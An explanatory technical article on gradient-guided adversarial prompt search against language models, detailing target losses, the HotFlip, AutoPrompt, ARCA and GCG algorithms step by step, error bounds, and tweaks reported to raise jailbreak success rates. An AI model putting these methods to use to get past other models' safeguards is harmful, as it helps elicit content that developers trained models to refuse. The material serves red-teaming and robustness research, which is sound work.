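# Why gradients poorly guide the search for adversarial prompts in language models

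## Tokens, embeddings and the search for an adversarial prompt

An adversarial prompt is text built, usually with an automated search, to make a language model produce output that its developers trained it not to produce. Researchers run such searches to find weaknesses in models and to test defences. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which describes an open toolbox of search methods, also applies them to recovering the prompt behind a generated image.

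Many of these methods rely on gradients. A gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which some quantity would change if that number changed slightly. Gradients made it easy to find adversarial inputs for neural networks that classify images, but they help much less with language models, partly because of the form in which these models take in text.

### From text to vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Its vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can use, and V is the size of that set. In *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain that developers don't use only whole words because any fixed list would miss some, as the number of distinct words keeps growing with the amount of text collected. With pieces of words, a model whose vocabulary contains "low" and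 "er" can represent "lower" even if that word never occurred in its training text.

Byte-pair encoding is a common way to choose the pieces. The algorithm starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin run it on the toy text "set new new renew reset renew". The letters n and e appear together four times, so "ne" becomes a token. Then "ne" and "w" join into "new", and a few merges later the prefix "re" becomes a token. Tens of thousands of merges over a very large collection of text produce vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words then get their own token, and rarer words split into several.

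This process produces a list of whole numbers. In *Transformers*, another chapter of the same textbook, "Thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. These are only row numbers, so token 4001 need not resemble token 4000. The model uses each number to pick a row from the embedding matrix E, which has V rows and d columns. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers that the model learned in training. The model then adds information about each token's position and does the rest of its computation with vectors rather than token numbers.

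There is a second way to write this lookup, and gradient attacks depend on it. Represent the token as a one-hot vector: V numbers, with a 1 at the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that vector by E multiplies every row of the table by 0 except one, which it multiplies by 1, and adds up the results. The sum is the chosen row. With a made-up vocabulary of four tokens and embeddings of two numbers, choosing the third token looks like this:

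$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -1.0 \\ 0.9 & 0.4 \\ -0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}
= \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The answer is the same as before, but the multiplication accepts any numbers, whereas the lookup table has no row for a token number such as 4,000.5. With 0.5 in the second and third places of the one-hot vector, the multiplication returns (0.2, 0.35), a vector that the rest of the network can process although it belongs to no token. Since the output varies smoothly with the entries of the one-hot vector, it has derivatives with respect to them.

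*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same notation for a whole prompt, writing a text of L tokens as a table of zeros and ones with L rows and V columns, in which each row sums to 1. An attacker can compute a derivative for every cell, but a real prompt can have only one 1 per row.

### What the attacker tries to lower

At the output, the model turns its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. It generates text by using these probabilities to choose a token, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

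Developers of chat models train them further so that they refuse certain requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model towards replies that human raters preferred. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) call a model "aligned" if its developers have tuned it not to generate harmful content. The word has broader meanings elsewhere, but this narrow sense suits the subject here.

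In the attack that Zou and colleagues study, the attacker leaves the user's request unchanged and adds tokens after it, called the adversarial suffix. The suffix need not make sense to a reader. A chat application then wraps the user's message, including the suffix, in its own text, which ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this makes the attack much harder than in some earlier experiments, where the attacker controlled the tokens directly before the model's output.

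To search for a suffix automatically, the attacker needs a number that falls as the suffix gets better. The usual choice is the target loss. The attacker fixes an output string in advance, typically an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and measures how improbable the model finds it. Let $x_{1:n}$ be the n tokens of the input, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ the H tokens of the target. Then

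$$
\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}).
$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability of one target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. Suppose the target has three tokens. A model that is about to refuse might give the first a probability of 0.001 and the others, once the first is in place, 0.9 and 0.8, for a loss of about 7.2. A suffix that raised the first probability to 0.5 and left the others unchanged would reduce the loss to about 1.0. The attacker tries to choose the suffix tokens, each from the V available, that minimize the loss.

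Zou and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both observed that a model which begins to comply tends to carry on, so an attacker can optimize for a polite opening to get the harmful answer that follows. Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not targeting the complete answer. Many different answers would satisfy the attacker, and the model may be unlikely to give the one written down in advance. A complete answer also fits only one request, while they wanted a suffix that works for many. Carlini and colleagues add that to optimize the actual behaviour, the attacker would have to generate the reply token by token and carry the gradient back through every step, whereas a fixed opening takes a single pass through the model.

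The target opening has to be long enough to commit the model to answering the request. Zou and colleagues note that if the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix could produce it by changing the request to one for a joke.

However, the opening phrase is only a stand-in for the attacker's real goal, and a model can produce it without complying. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, produced the abusive phrase that the attack targeted and then immediately said it was kidding. A model could also comply fully in words the attacker never targeted. The choice of phrase can materially change how harmful the output is, according to work cited in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026). Researchers therefore usually report an attack success rate alongside or instead of the loss. This is the share of test requests for which the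 attack elicits the unwanted behaviour, as determined by a stated judge, which may be a list of keywords, another language model or a person. The affirmative opening has nonetheless remained a standard target, and Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolbox uses one in its example of a jailbreak, the common name for an attack that gets past a model's safeguards.

Computing gradients of this loss requires white-box access, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) defines as complete knowledge of the model's architecture, weights and gradients, in contrast to black-box access, where the attacker sees none of the internals. Access can fall between the two, since some services reveal probabilities and others return only text. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access to it.

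An attacker who can read a model's weights can use them to compute gradients, but may still have to deliver the resulting prompt as ordinary text, for instance to try it on a commercial chatbot. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can skip the tokens and feed any vectors they like into the network.

### Small steps in pixels, jumps in tokens

An image reaches a neural network as a grid of numbers. These are technically discrete too, because a colour value in an ordinary image file has 256 possible levels, but the levels are close enough together that treating them as continuous does little harm. The gradient then gives the direction to change each pixel to help the attacker. The attacker moves all the pixels slightly in those directions, computes the gradient again, and repeats. The gradient-based estimate is roughly right for such small changes, and thousands of small gains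 add up, often without any change that a person would notice.

A prompt can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. The smallest edit that keeps its length is a token swap, which replaces one token with another. In the one-hot vector, one entry falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, so each changes by its full range. The model then uses a different row of the embedding matrix. Even replacing "big" with "large", which hardly alters a sentence for a human reader, is a jump between two rows, with no token a tenth of the way along. The gradient describes what happens very close to the current prompt, but all other prompts are farther away.

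Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, ran white-box attacks on both images and text. For images, they allowed each pixel value to change by at most 4/255 of its range. Gradient steps within that limit cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, from 72.67% to 10.89% on a set of visual questions. Random changes left it at 54%, even though a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all 50 random attempts. For text, they used gradients to choose five tokens to put in front of arithmetic word problems, which cut the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model from 77.33% to 61.44%.

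That fits the contrast but is weak evidence for it, because the two models and their tasks differ. Token attacks also didn't always have so little effect, so limiting an attacker to tokens doesn't reliably protect a model. The study mainly examined models that reason in a handful of continuous vectors instead of written words, and one of these, CODI, dropped from 56% to 3.89% under five-token prefixes.

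A cleaner comparison keeps the language model fixed and changes only what the attacker may put into it. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked open chat models by optimizing input vectors directly, without requiring them to match any token. When they optimized a separate attack for each harmful request, at least one attempt succeeded for every request on nearly all the models they tried, and for at least 99.4% of requests on the others. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that an attack of this type on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 had to compute the loss and its gradient only 8.8 times on average, orders of magnitude fewer than the token attacks of the time.

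The gap has also appeared in newer models. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimized a single vector that made reasoning models deliberate endlessly, but the effect disappeared when they replaced the vector with the nearest real token.

Attacks restricted to tokens, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG; Zou and colleagues, 2023), sometimes succeed, but they need far more computation and fail more often than attacks on continuous inputs. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on attacks and defences for language models has stalled. It reports that automated gradient attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and consistently found the worst inputs, whereas the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. This difference is puzzling because an attacker with white-box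 access can compute gradients in both cases, and language models are easy to attack when the input is continuous.

### Weak search or robust models

Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023, when two of the leading token attacks mostly failed to make an aligned chat model produce toxic text. They saw two possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that prompts that would elicit the unwanted behaviour exist, perhaps in large numbers, but the search methods fail to find them because a gradient is a poor guide to token swaps. If so, a better method would succeed against the same model.

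The other possibility is that the models are robust in token space, meaning that no sequence of tokens elicits the behaviour, or none that an attacker could find with a stated amount of effort. The success of attacks with free vectors does not rule this out, because those vectors may lie in regions that no text can reach. Training on text might have made a model safe at the embeddings of real tokens but left it vulnerable between them.

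When an attack fails, the loss stops falling and the model keeps refusing, whether the model is robust or the search is weak. The failure is a measure of safety in the first case, but only a measure of the search in the second. The two explanations are also harder to separate if robustness means that no adversarial prompt can be found with a stated amount of effort, because the effort required depends on the best search method available. A model that is robust in this sense can stop being so as soon as someone publishes a better algorithm.

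## How a gradient is used to score token swaps

Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000, as in Vicuna and Llama 2. The attacker can replace any of the 20 tokens with any of the 31,999 others, which gives about 640,000 possible swaps at every step. Testing every swap would reliably find the best one, but the attacker would have to run the model on each new prompt and compute the target loss. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass, and doing 640,000 of them to change a single token is usually impractical. In white-box attacks on text, attackers therefore use the gradient to guess which swaps are worth testing.

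### Deriving the score

After a forward pass computes the loss, a backward pass computes gradients by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back to the input. This gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every number computed along the way, including those in the embeddings. The backward pass takes a small multiple of the compute of a forward pass, however many derivatives the attacker wants. Let $v_t$ be the embedding at position $t$ of the prompt, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $v_t$. Both consist of $d$ numbers.

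The attacker needs derivatives with respect to the one-hot vector, which are easy to get from $g_t$. Write $z_{t,i}$ for the entry that belongs to token i at position t, and $e_i$ for the embedding of token i. In this notation, the multiplication that looks up the embedding is

$$
v_t = \sum_{i=1}^{V} z_{t,i}\, e_i .
$$

Raising $z_{t,i}$ by a tiny amount ε adds ε times $e_i$ to the embedding, and this changes the loss by about ε times the dot product of $g_t$ and $e_i$. (A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.) So, as Li, Li and colleagues (2024) set out in *Faster-GCG*,

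$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{t,i}} = g_t \cdot e_i .
$$

This is not quite the predicted effect of a swap, because it describes adding a little of token i while the current token stays where it is. A swap also takes the current token out. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wrote the swap as a vector with −1 in the place of the old token, +1 in the place of the new one and 0 everywhere else, and took the derivative in that direction. If c is the current token, the predicted change in loss is

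$$
\widehat{\Delta \mathcal{L}}(c \to i) = g_t \cdot e_i - g_t \cdot e_c = g_t \cdot (e_i - e_c).
$$

This is the linear estimate. A negative value predicts that the swap will lower the loss.

Many descriptions of these attacks leave out the term for the current token and rank candidates by $g_t \cdot e_i$ alone. This doesn't affect the ranking within one position, because the omitted term is the same for every candidate there, but it can change the ranking across positions. Suppose the current token scores −3 at one position and the best candidate there scores −4, while at another position the current token scores 2 and the best candidate −1. Ranking by $g_t \cdot e_i$ puts the first swap ahead, but its predicted change is only −1, compared with −3 for the second.

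Scoring the swaps takes very little compute. A single backward pass gives $g_t$ for every position of the prompt, and multiplying $g_t$ by the embedding matrix scores all V tokens at that position. In Vicuna-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, d is 4,096, so scoring all 640,000 swaps takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, fewer than the model needs to process one token of text.

Scoring swaps this way takes little compute because it uses little information. The model has run once, on the current prompt, and has processed none of the candidates. All 32,000 scores at a position come from the same 4,096 numbers in $g_t$, and they differ only because the candidates' embeddings differ. Two tokens with almost the same embedding get almost the same score. If two tokens lie in the same direction from the current one and the second is twice as far away, its predicted change is exactly twice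 as large.

An example with embeddings of two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the current token have the embedding (0, 0), and let the gradient there be (−1, −0.2), so the loss falls quickly as the first number rises and slowly as the second does. There are two candidates, A at (2, 0) and B at (0.5, 0.5). Their predicted changes are

$$
\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad (-1)(2) + (-0.2)(0) = -2.0,\\
B:&\quad (-1)(0.5) + (-0.2)(0.5) = -0.6 .
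\end{aligned}
$$

By this estimate, A is more than three times as good as B. But the gradient is reliable only for small moves. Moving one hundredth of the way towards A should lower the loss by about 0.02, and the figure of −2.0 is that number multiplied by a hundred. Whether A actually beats B depends on how the loss changes over the rest of the way, and the only way to find out is to run the model once with A in the prompt and once with B.

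### From HotFlip to GCG

The main gradient attacks on tokens all use this score. They differ in how much they rely on it and in how many swaps they test before choosing one.

HotFlip relies completely on the gradient to score swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics, so their tokens were mostly single characters and their vocabulary was an alphabet. To make the classifier wrong, they looked for swaps that would raise the loss on the correct topic rather than lower the loss on a target. In one example, changing one letter of a report about the South African township of Soweto changed its classification from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

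HotFlip uses one forward and one backward pass to predict the effect of every possible character swap, and can immediately make the swap with the best prediction. To combine several edits, it uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising edited texts (ten in these experiments) and adds one more edit to each. It computes a new gradient after every edit, but ranks the edited texts by the sum of the predicted changes rather than by the classifier's actual loss. For r edits and a beam of width b, this takes on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every swap in a text of L characters would take about brLV forward passes.

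Trusting the estimate worked well here. By changing at most a tenth of the characters, HotFlip got the classifier to choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. The test was lenient, though, because any of three wrong topics counted as a success. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that read whole words, and allowed only swaps likely to preserve the meaning, they found adversarial examples for only 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right.

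In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) took on the harder problem of finding a short sequence of tokens, called a trigger, that would produce a chosen output when placed next to any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs and computed the same linear estimate from the average. Then, at each position of the trigger from left to right, they ran the model with each of the k best-scoring tokens in place and kept the ones with the lowest actual loss on the batch. In their experiments, k was between 20 and 100.

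They report that this "greatly improves results". In some models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy from about 90% to under 1% on pairs where it does follow. The attack also worked on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, where they tested 100 candidates per position. After a swap in a GPT-2 trigger, they turned the trigger back into text and split it into tokens again, because the new text might not split into the same tokens that the attack had just scored. This rarely mattered for triggers of three to six tokens.

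Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) designed *AutoPrompt* to study what models that fill in blanks in a text had learned in training, not to attack them. It searches for extra tokens that get such a model to do a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The procedure picks one position, shortlists the k tokens with the best linear estimates, tests each with a forward pass, and keeps the best. The researchers drew up the shortlist with one batch of examples and tested it on another. For the film reviews, they tried shortlists of 10 and 100. They estimate that drawing up the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, so when k is 100, nearly all of the computation goes into the tests.

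Taking more candidates is one way to cope with a bad estimate. Another is to improve the estimate, which Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) attempted in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. Their algorithm, ARCA, doesn't compute the gradient at the current token. It puts k random tokens into the position one after another, computes the gradient at each, and averages:

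$$
\text{score}(i) = e_i \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} g_t^{(j)},
$$

where $g_t^{(j)}$ is the gradient with the j-th random token in position t. Jones and colleagues used 32 random tokens, whose gradients a single batch can supply, and then tested the 32 candidates with the best scores. (They were maximizing a quantity, so for them the best scores were the highest.)

ARCA averages gradients taken at random tokens because a linear estimate gets worse with distance, and most of the vocabulary is far from the current token. In the example above, the gradient at (0, 0) contains no information about the slope near A, but the random tokens may include some that lie closer to A. Averaging was also expected to reduce the noise in the estimate. The estimate is still linear, however, because the average is also a list of d numbers and the V scores are still dot products with it. ARCA therefore replaces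 a slope that fits the neighbourhood of one token well with one that is meant to fit the whole vocabulary tolerably.

Averaging improved the search in an experiment that looked for prompts to make GPT-2 produce a given three-token toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs and AutoPrompt in 29%, excluding phrases that no method ever produced. The researchers attributed the whole difference to averaging, since the rest of the procedure was effectively the same.

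ARCA can also search for the output along with the prompt, but the gradient has a more basic flaw when the algorithm changes an output token. It reflects how the new token would affect the probability of the tokens after it, but not how probable the new token itself is given the text before it. The last output token has no tokens after it, so the gradient of the log-probability there is zero. Jones and colleagues calculated the missing part exactly, since one forward pass gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at that position, and used the linear estimate only for the remaining terms.

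GCG, which Zou and colleagues published a few months after ARCA, goes back to the plain gradient at the current token. They describe it as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position first and then looks for the best token to put there, while GCG shortlists tokens at every position of the suffix and tests swaps at different positions in the same round. The change adds no tests, but on one 2023 benchmark it raised the share of harmful strings that Vicuna-7B exactly reproduced from 25% to 88%. Zou and colleagues call the effect surprisingly large and do not explain it. One likely reason is that some positions already hold a good token, so a method that picks the position in advance sometimes uses a whole round of tests where there is little to gain.

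### One step of GCG

In the original experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, the shortlist had 256 tokens per position, and the attack ran for 500 steps with 512 tests per step. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single step works as follows.

1. The attack runs the model once forward and once backward on the current prompt. This gives a table of scores with 20 rows, one for each suffix position, and 32,000 columns.
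2. In each row it keeps the 256 tokens with the lowest scores, meaning those with the largest predicted drop in loss. That leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps out of about 640,000.
3. It draws 512 swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's shortlist, with equal chances for all.
4. It builds the 512 new suffixes, each of which differs from the current one in a single token, and computes the target loss of each with a forward pass.
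5. The suffix with the lowest loss becomes the current suffix for the next step.

The scores have no influence after the second item on this list. The draw doesn't depend on rank within the shortlist, so the token in 256th place is as likely to be tested as the token in first place. With 512 draws from 5,120 swaps, that chance is about one in ten. So in roughly nine steps out of ten, GCG doesn't test the swap with the best gradient score.

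GCG chooses among the 512 tested swaps by their actual loss, not their predicted change. Suppose the current loss is 2.1. One swap has a predicted change of −1.5 but an actual loss of 2.4. Another, near the bottom of its shortlist, has a predicted change of −0.3 and an actual loss of 1.9. GCG takes the second if no other tested swap has a lower loss. The published algorithm does not compare the new suffix's loss with the current one's, so if all 512 swaps make the loss worse, GCG still takes the best of them and the loss goes up.

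So GCG can work even if the linear estimate is inaccurate, as long as helpful swaps are more common in the shortlists than in the whole vocabulary. The 512 tests then separate the helpful swaps from the others. Whether the gradient is worth computing, rather than just testing random tokens, depends on how much more common helpful swaps are in the shortlists.

A useless token on the shortlist wastes at most a few of the 512 tests, but a good token that the estimate ranks 257th or lower at its position can't be found in that step, however many swaps the attacker tests. It can make a later shortlist only after another swap changes the prompt, and therefore the gradient.

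Scoring the one-hot entries also makes it easy to attack several models together. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix for many requests and several models by summing all the gradients before shortlisting swaps. This works for Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B because they have the same vocabulary, so each produces 32,000 scores in the same order. Their embedding gradients can't be added because they have different lengths, 4,096 and 5,120.

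GCG needs only a differentiable loss, so researchers have also used it for other purposes. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), Melamed, McCabe and colleagues used it to find garbled prompts that make a model respond much as it would to a given ordinary prompt. Their loss was again a negative log-probability, but the targets were 100 texts that the model had generated in response to the ordinary prompt. In *ADAPT* (2025), Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins used the same kind of gradient-guided swap to look for text that strongly activates a chosen direction inside Google's Gemma 2 2B, to work out what the direction represents. They state that the method assumes the gradient value at a token's index predicts how the loss will change when that token is swapped in.

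### What an exact score would save

Over 500 steps, GCG computes 500 gradients and tests 512 × 500 = 256,000 suffixes. The tests take almost all of the computation. GCG keeps no record of what it has tried, so it repeats some tests. Li and colleagues found that about 6% of the suffixes it evaluated had already come up in the same attack. The shortlists still greatly reduce the number of tests, since testing all 640,000 swaps in a single step would take two and a half times as many forward passes as all the tests in the attack.

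If the linear estimate were exact, the attacker wouldn't need these tests. At each step, the attacker would compute the gradient and make the swap with the lowest predicted change, for a total of 500 forward and 500 backward passes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, and attribute GCG's need for as many as 512 candidates to the large gap between the gradient and the actual effect of a swap.

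Even if the scores were exact, choosing the best single swap at each step could still lead to a local optimum, a suffix that no single swap improves even though better suffixes exist. Reaching a better one may require changing two or more tokens together, but each score is for changing one token while all the others stay the same.

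## Why the linear estimate fails when a whole token is replaced

The linear estimate would be exact if the loss changed at a constant rate from the current token's embedding to the candidate's. In a language model the rate changes along the way, but the gradient gives only the rate at the start. The error depends on how quickly the rate changes and how far away the candidate is.

### An error that can grow with the square of the distance

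Fix every token of the prompt except the one at position $t$, and let $\mathcal{L}(v)$ be the loss with the vector $v$ in that position. Write $\delta$ for $e_i - e_c$, the step from the current token's embedding to the candidate's. The true change in loss is the slope added up over the whole step:

$$
\mathcal{L}(e_i) - \mathcal{L}(e_c) = \int_0^1 \nabla\mathcal{L}(e_c + s\,\delta)\cdot\delta \; ds = g_t\cdot\delta + R .
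$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Its first term, $g_t\cdot\delta$, is the linear estimate, and the remainder $R$ is everything the estimate misses.

To limit the size of $R$, we need a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Suppose there is a number $K$, called a Lipschitz constant, such that the gradients at any two points differ by a vector no longer than $K$ times the distance between the points. At a fraction $s$ of the way to the candidate, the gradient can then have changed by at most $K s \lVert\delta\rVert$. Putting this into the integral gives

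$$
|R| \;\le\; \int_0^1 K s\, \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \, ds \;=\; \frac{K}{2}\,\lVert e_i - e_c\rVert^2 .
$$

*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) uses this bound to analyse a method for sampling from discrete distributions. The method scores changes to one-hot variables with the same formula that token attacks use.

The estimated change in loss grows in proportion to the distance, but the bound on its error grows with the square of the distance. If a candidate were ten times closer in the same direction, its predicted change would be ten times smaller and its largest possible error a hundred times smaller. This is why many small steps work so well on images. By the same bound, a swap is certain to lower the loss if its predicted drop is larger than $\frac{K}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. If a candidate is too far away to meet this condition, swapping it in may raise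 or lower the loss.

The example from the previous section, with candidates A at (2, 0) and B at (0.5, 0.5), shows what can go wrong. Suppose that moving from the current token at (0, 0) to the point $(x, y)$ changes the loss by

$$
-x - 0.2y + 0.8x^2 + 0.1y^2 .
$$

The gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, −0.2), as before, so the predictions are the same. The squared terms supply the remainder.

| Candidate | Distance | Predicted change | Remainder | True change |
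|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | −2.0 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| B | 0.71 | −0.6 | +0.225 | −0.375 |

The ranking reverses because A raises the loss and B lowers it. Here $K$ is 1.6, so the error for B is at most 0.4. This is less than the predicted drop of 0.6, so the attacker could have known in advance that B would help. For A the bound is 3.2, which is large enough to allow the loss to rise.

The gradient at (0, 0) was correct, and the loss falls at first on the way to A. It reaches its lowest point, 0.31 below the start, less than a third of the way there. It returns to its starting level five eighths of the way along and keeps rising. An attacker who could feed in any vector would stop at the lowest point, but no token lies there.

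In one-hot space, every swap has the same length, $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, so no swap is small. The bound on the linear estimate's error is therefore the same for a near-synonym as for an unrelated token. Distances between embeddings vary, so they are more useful for guessing which estimates to trust.

Grathwohl and colleagues also bounded how much the error can reduce their sampler's efficiency. The sampler uses the gradient to propose a change, then computes the actual function to decide whether to accept it. Each step is at least $c = e^{-KD^2/2}$ times as efficient as a step that uses exact differences, where $D$ is the length of the longest allowed change. For a grid of weakly coupled binary variables, $K$ is at most 0.8 and $D$ is 1, so $c$ is at least 0.67 however large the grid. For a one-hot swap, $D^2$ is 2 and $c$ is $e^{-K}$. If $K$ were 10, $c$ would be about 1 in 22,000.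 The gradient could still be useful, since $c$ is only a worst case, but the theorem would no longer offer any practical assurance.

They also note that many different continuous functions can take the same values on the discrete inputs. This is a deeper problem for the attacker than distance. Take any loss, written as a function of the one-hot entries $z_i$ at one position, and add

$$
\sum_{i=1}^{V} a_i\, z_i (1 - z_i).
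$$

Every entry of a one-hot vector is 0 or 1, so the added sum is zero and no prompt's loss changes. But the derivative for each candidate token rises by $a_i$, and these numbers could be chosen to rank the candidates in any order. So the losses of real prompts don't determine the gradient, which also depends on how the network handles fractional inputs that never occurred in its training text. The gradient may still be informative, since nobody builds a language model with such a term and related tokens often have similar embeddings, but training a model to predict text doesn't directly make its gradient informative.

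### Where the curvature comes from

Much of a language model's computation is multiplication by fixed matrices, which is linear and causes no error in the estimate. The curvature comes from the steps in between, such as normalization, which in most current models rescales a vector to a standard length before each module processes it. Suppose the standard length is 1, the vector is (1, 0) and a swap adds (0, 3) to it. Near (1, 0), the second number grows at the same rate after rescaling as before it, so the linear estimate for that number is 3. Normalization actually rescales the new vector, (1, 3), to about (0.32, 0.95), and it could never produce a 3 because no number in a vector of length 1 can exceed 1.

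Attention is another source of error, and research on how models work internally has examined it in detail. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt, replace the output of a single internal component with its value from a second prompt, and measure how the model's answer changes. Each component requires its own forward pass. A 70-billion-parameter model with a prompt of 1,024 tokens would need 2.7 billion passes for the neurons alone, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching instead estimates each change by subtracting the old value from the new one and multiplying the result by the gradient at the old value. This is the formula for a token swap, applied to a vector inside the network rather than at its input.

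Kramár and colleagues compared these estimates with exact measurements and found two common ways in which the estimates miss important components. The first occurs when attention is saturated. For each token, an attention head scores that token and every earlier one, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one score changes, its weight $w$ follows an S-shaped curve with slope $w(1-w)$, which is nearly flat where $w$ is close to 0 or 1.

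Suppose a token in the suffix has an attention weight of 0.001 and a swap would raise its score by 10. The slope is about 0.001, so the linear estimate of the new weight is about 0.011, but the true value is 0.96. The estimate therefore makes a token that would receive nearly all of the head's attention look almost irrelevant. It also fails when the weight starts near 1. If a token has a weight of 0.999 and a swap would lower its score by 10, the estimate is 0.989 and the true value is 0.04.

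In the open model Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many components that ranked high by true effect but low by estimated effect, especially among the vectors that determine attention scores. They fixed most of these cases by computing the attention softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

The linear estimate also fails because a swapped token affects the output by many routes, whose effects can partly cancel. The new token affects every later token that attends to it, in every layer, and those tokens affect others in turn. Suppose the direct route lowers the loss by 1.00 and the indirect routes raise it by 0.90, for a true change of −0.10. If the linear estimate for the indirect routes is 10% too high, at 0.99, the estimated total change is −0.01, which is ten times too small.

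To disrupt such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues blocked the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputed the estimate each time and averaged the sizes of the estimates. They checked the three components whose estimates improved most. For two of them, the direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as the total effects, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation of a direct effect doesn't explain its improvement.

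Despite these failures, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any of the alternatives in the comparison. But its task is probably easier than a token attack. A patched value usually comes from a closely matched prompt, while a candidate token can be anything in the vocabulary. The patch is also often applied partway through the network, which leaves fewer layers to make its effect on the loss nonlinear.

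The errors are also partly systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. They measured a small sample exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model from 2024, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates.

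Adding the same number to every estimate would not change GCG's shortlist, which depends only on the order of the estimates. GCG could compute such a shift from the hundreds of exact measurements it already makes per step, but an attacker would need a separate correction for each token. Zhang and colleagues learned separate corrections for components from earlier prompts for the same task. In a GCG attack, a token's error may not carry over as well, because the surrounding suffix keeps changing.

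### Where in the network the estimate breaks down

Attribution patching gives indirect evidence about token swaps. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li and colleagues studied GCG attacks on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They built a suffix and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors at each layer. Then they changed suffix tokens at random and, for each new prompt, compared the actual loss with the dot product of that prompt's vectors and the original gradient.

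After the 14th of the model's 32 layers, the correlation was above 0.8, so the gradient predicted the effect of quite large changes well. This suggests that much of the linear estimate's error arises between the swapped token's embedding and the middle layers.

The correlation also depended on token position. In the middle of the network, it was very weak at the suffix tokens but high at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. This may be partly because information about the suffix has already moved to later positions by the middle layers, so the vectors at the suffix no longer affect the loss much.

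The same researchers split the gradient into parts. Each layer of the model has two modules, one for attention and one that processes each token separately. Each module adds its output to the vector it received:

$$
z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m).
$$

The first term is the skip connection, which passes the vector on unchanged, and $R_m$ is the module. The gradient with respect to $z_m$ is therefore also a sum of two parts, one through the skip connection and one through the module. At the 100th step of the attack, averaged over 100 requests, the two parts pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks.

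Li and colleagues then multiplied the module's part by 0.5 in every block. The share of suffixes that made the model produce the exact target string rose from 54% to 72%, and the attack success rate, scored by a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, rose from 38% to 62%. When they reduced the skip connection's part instead, both rates fell to zero.

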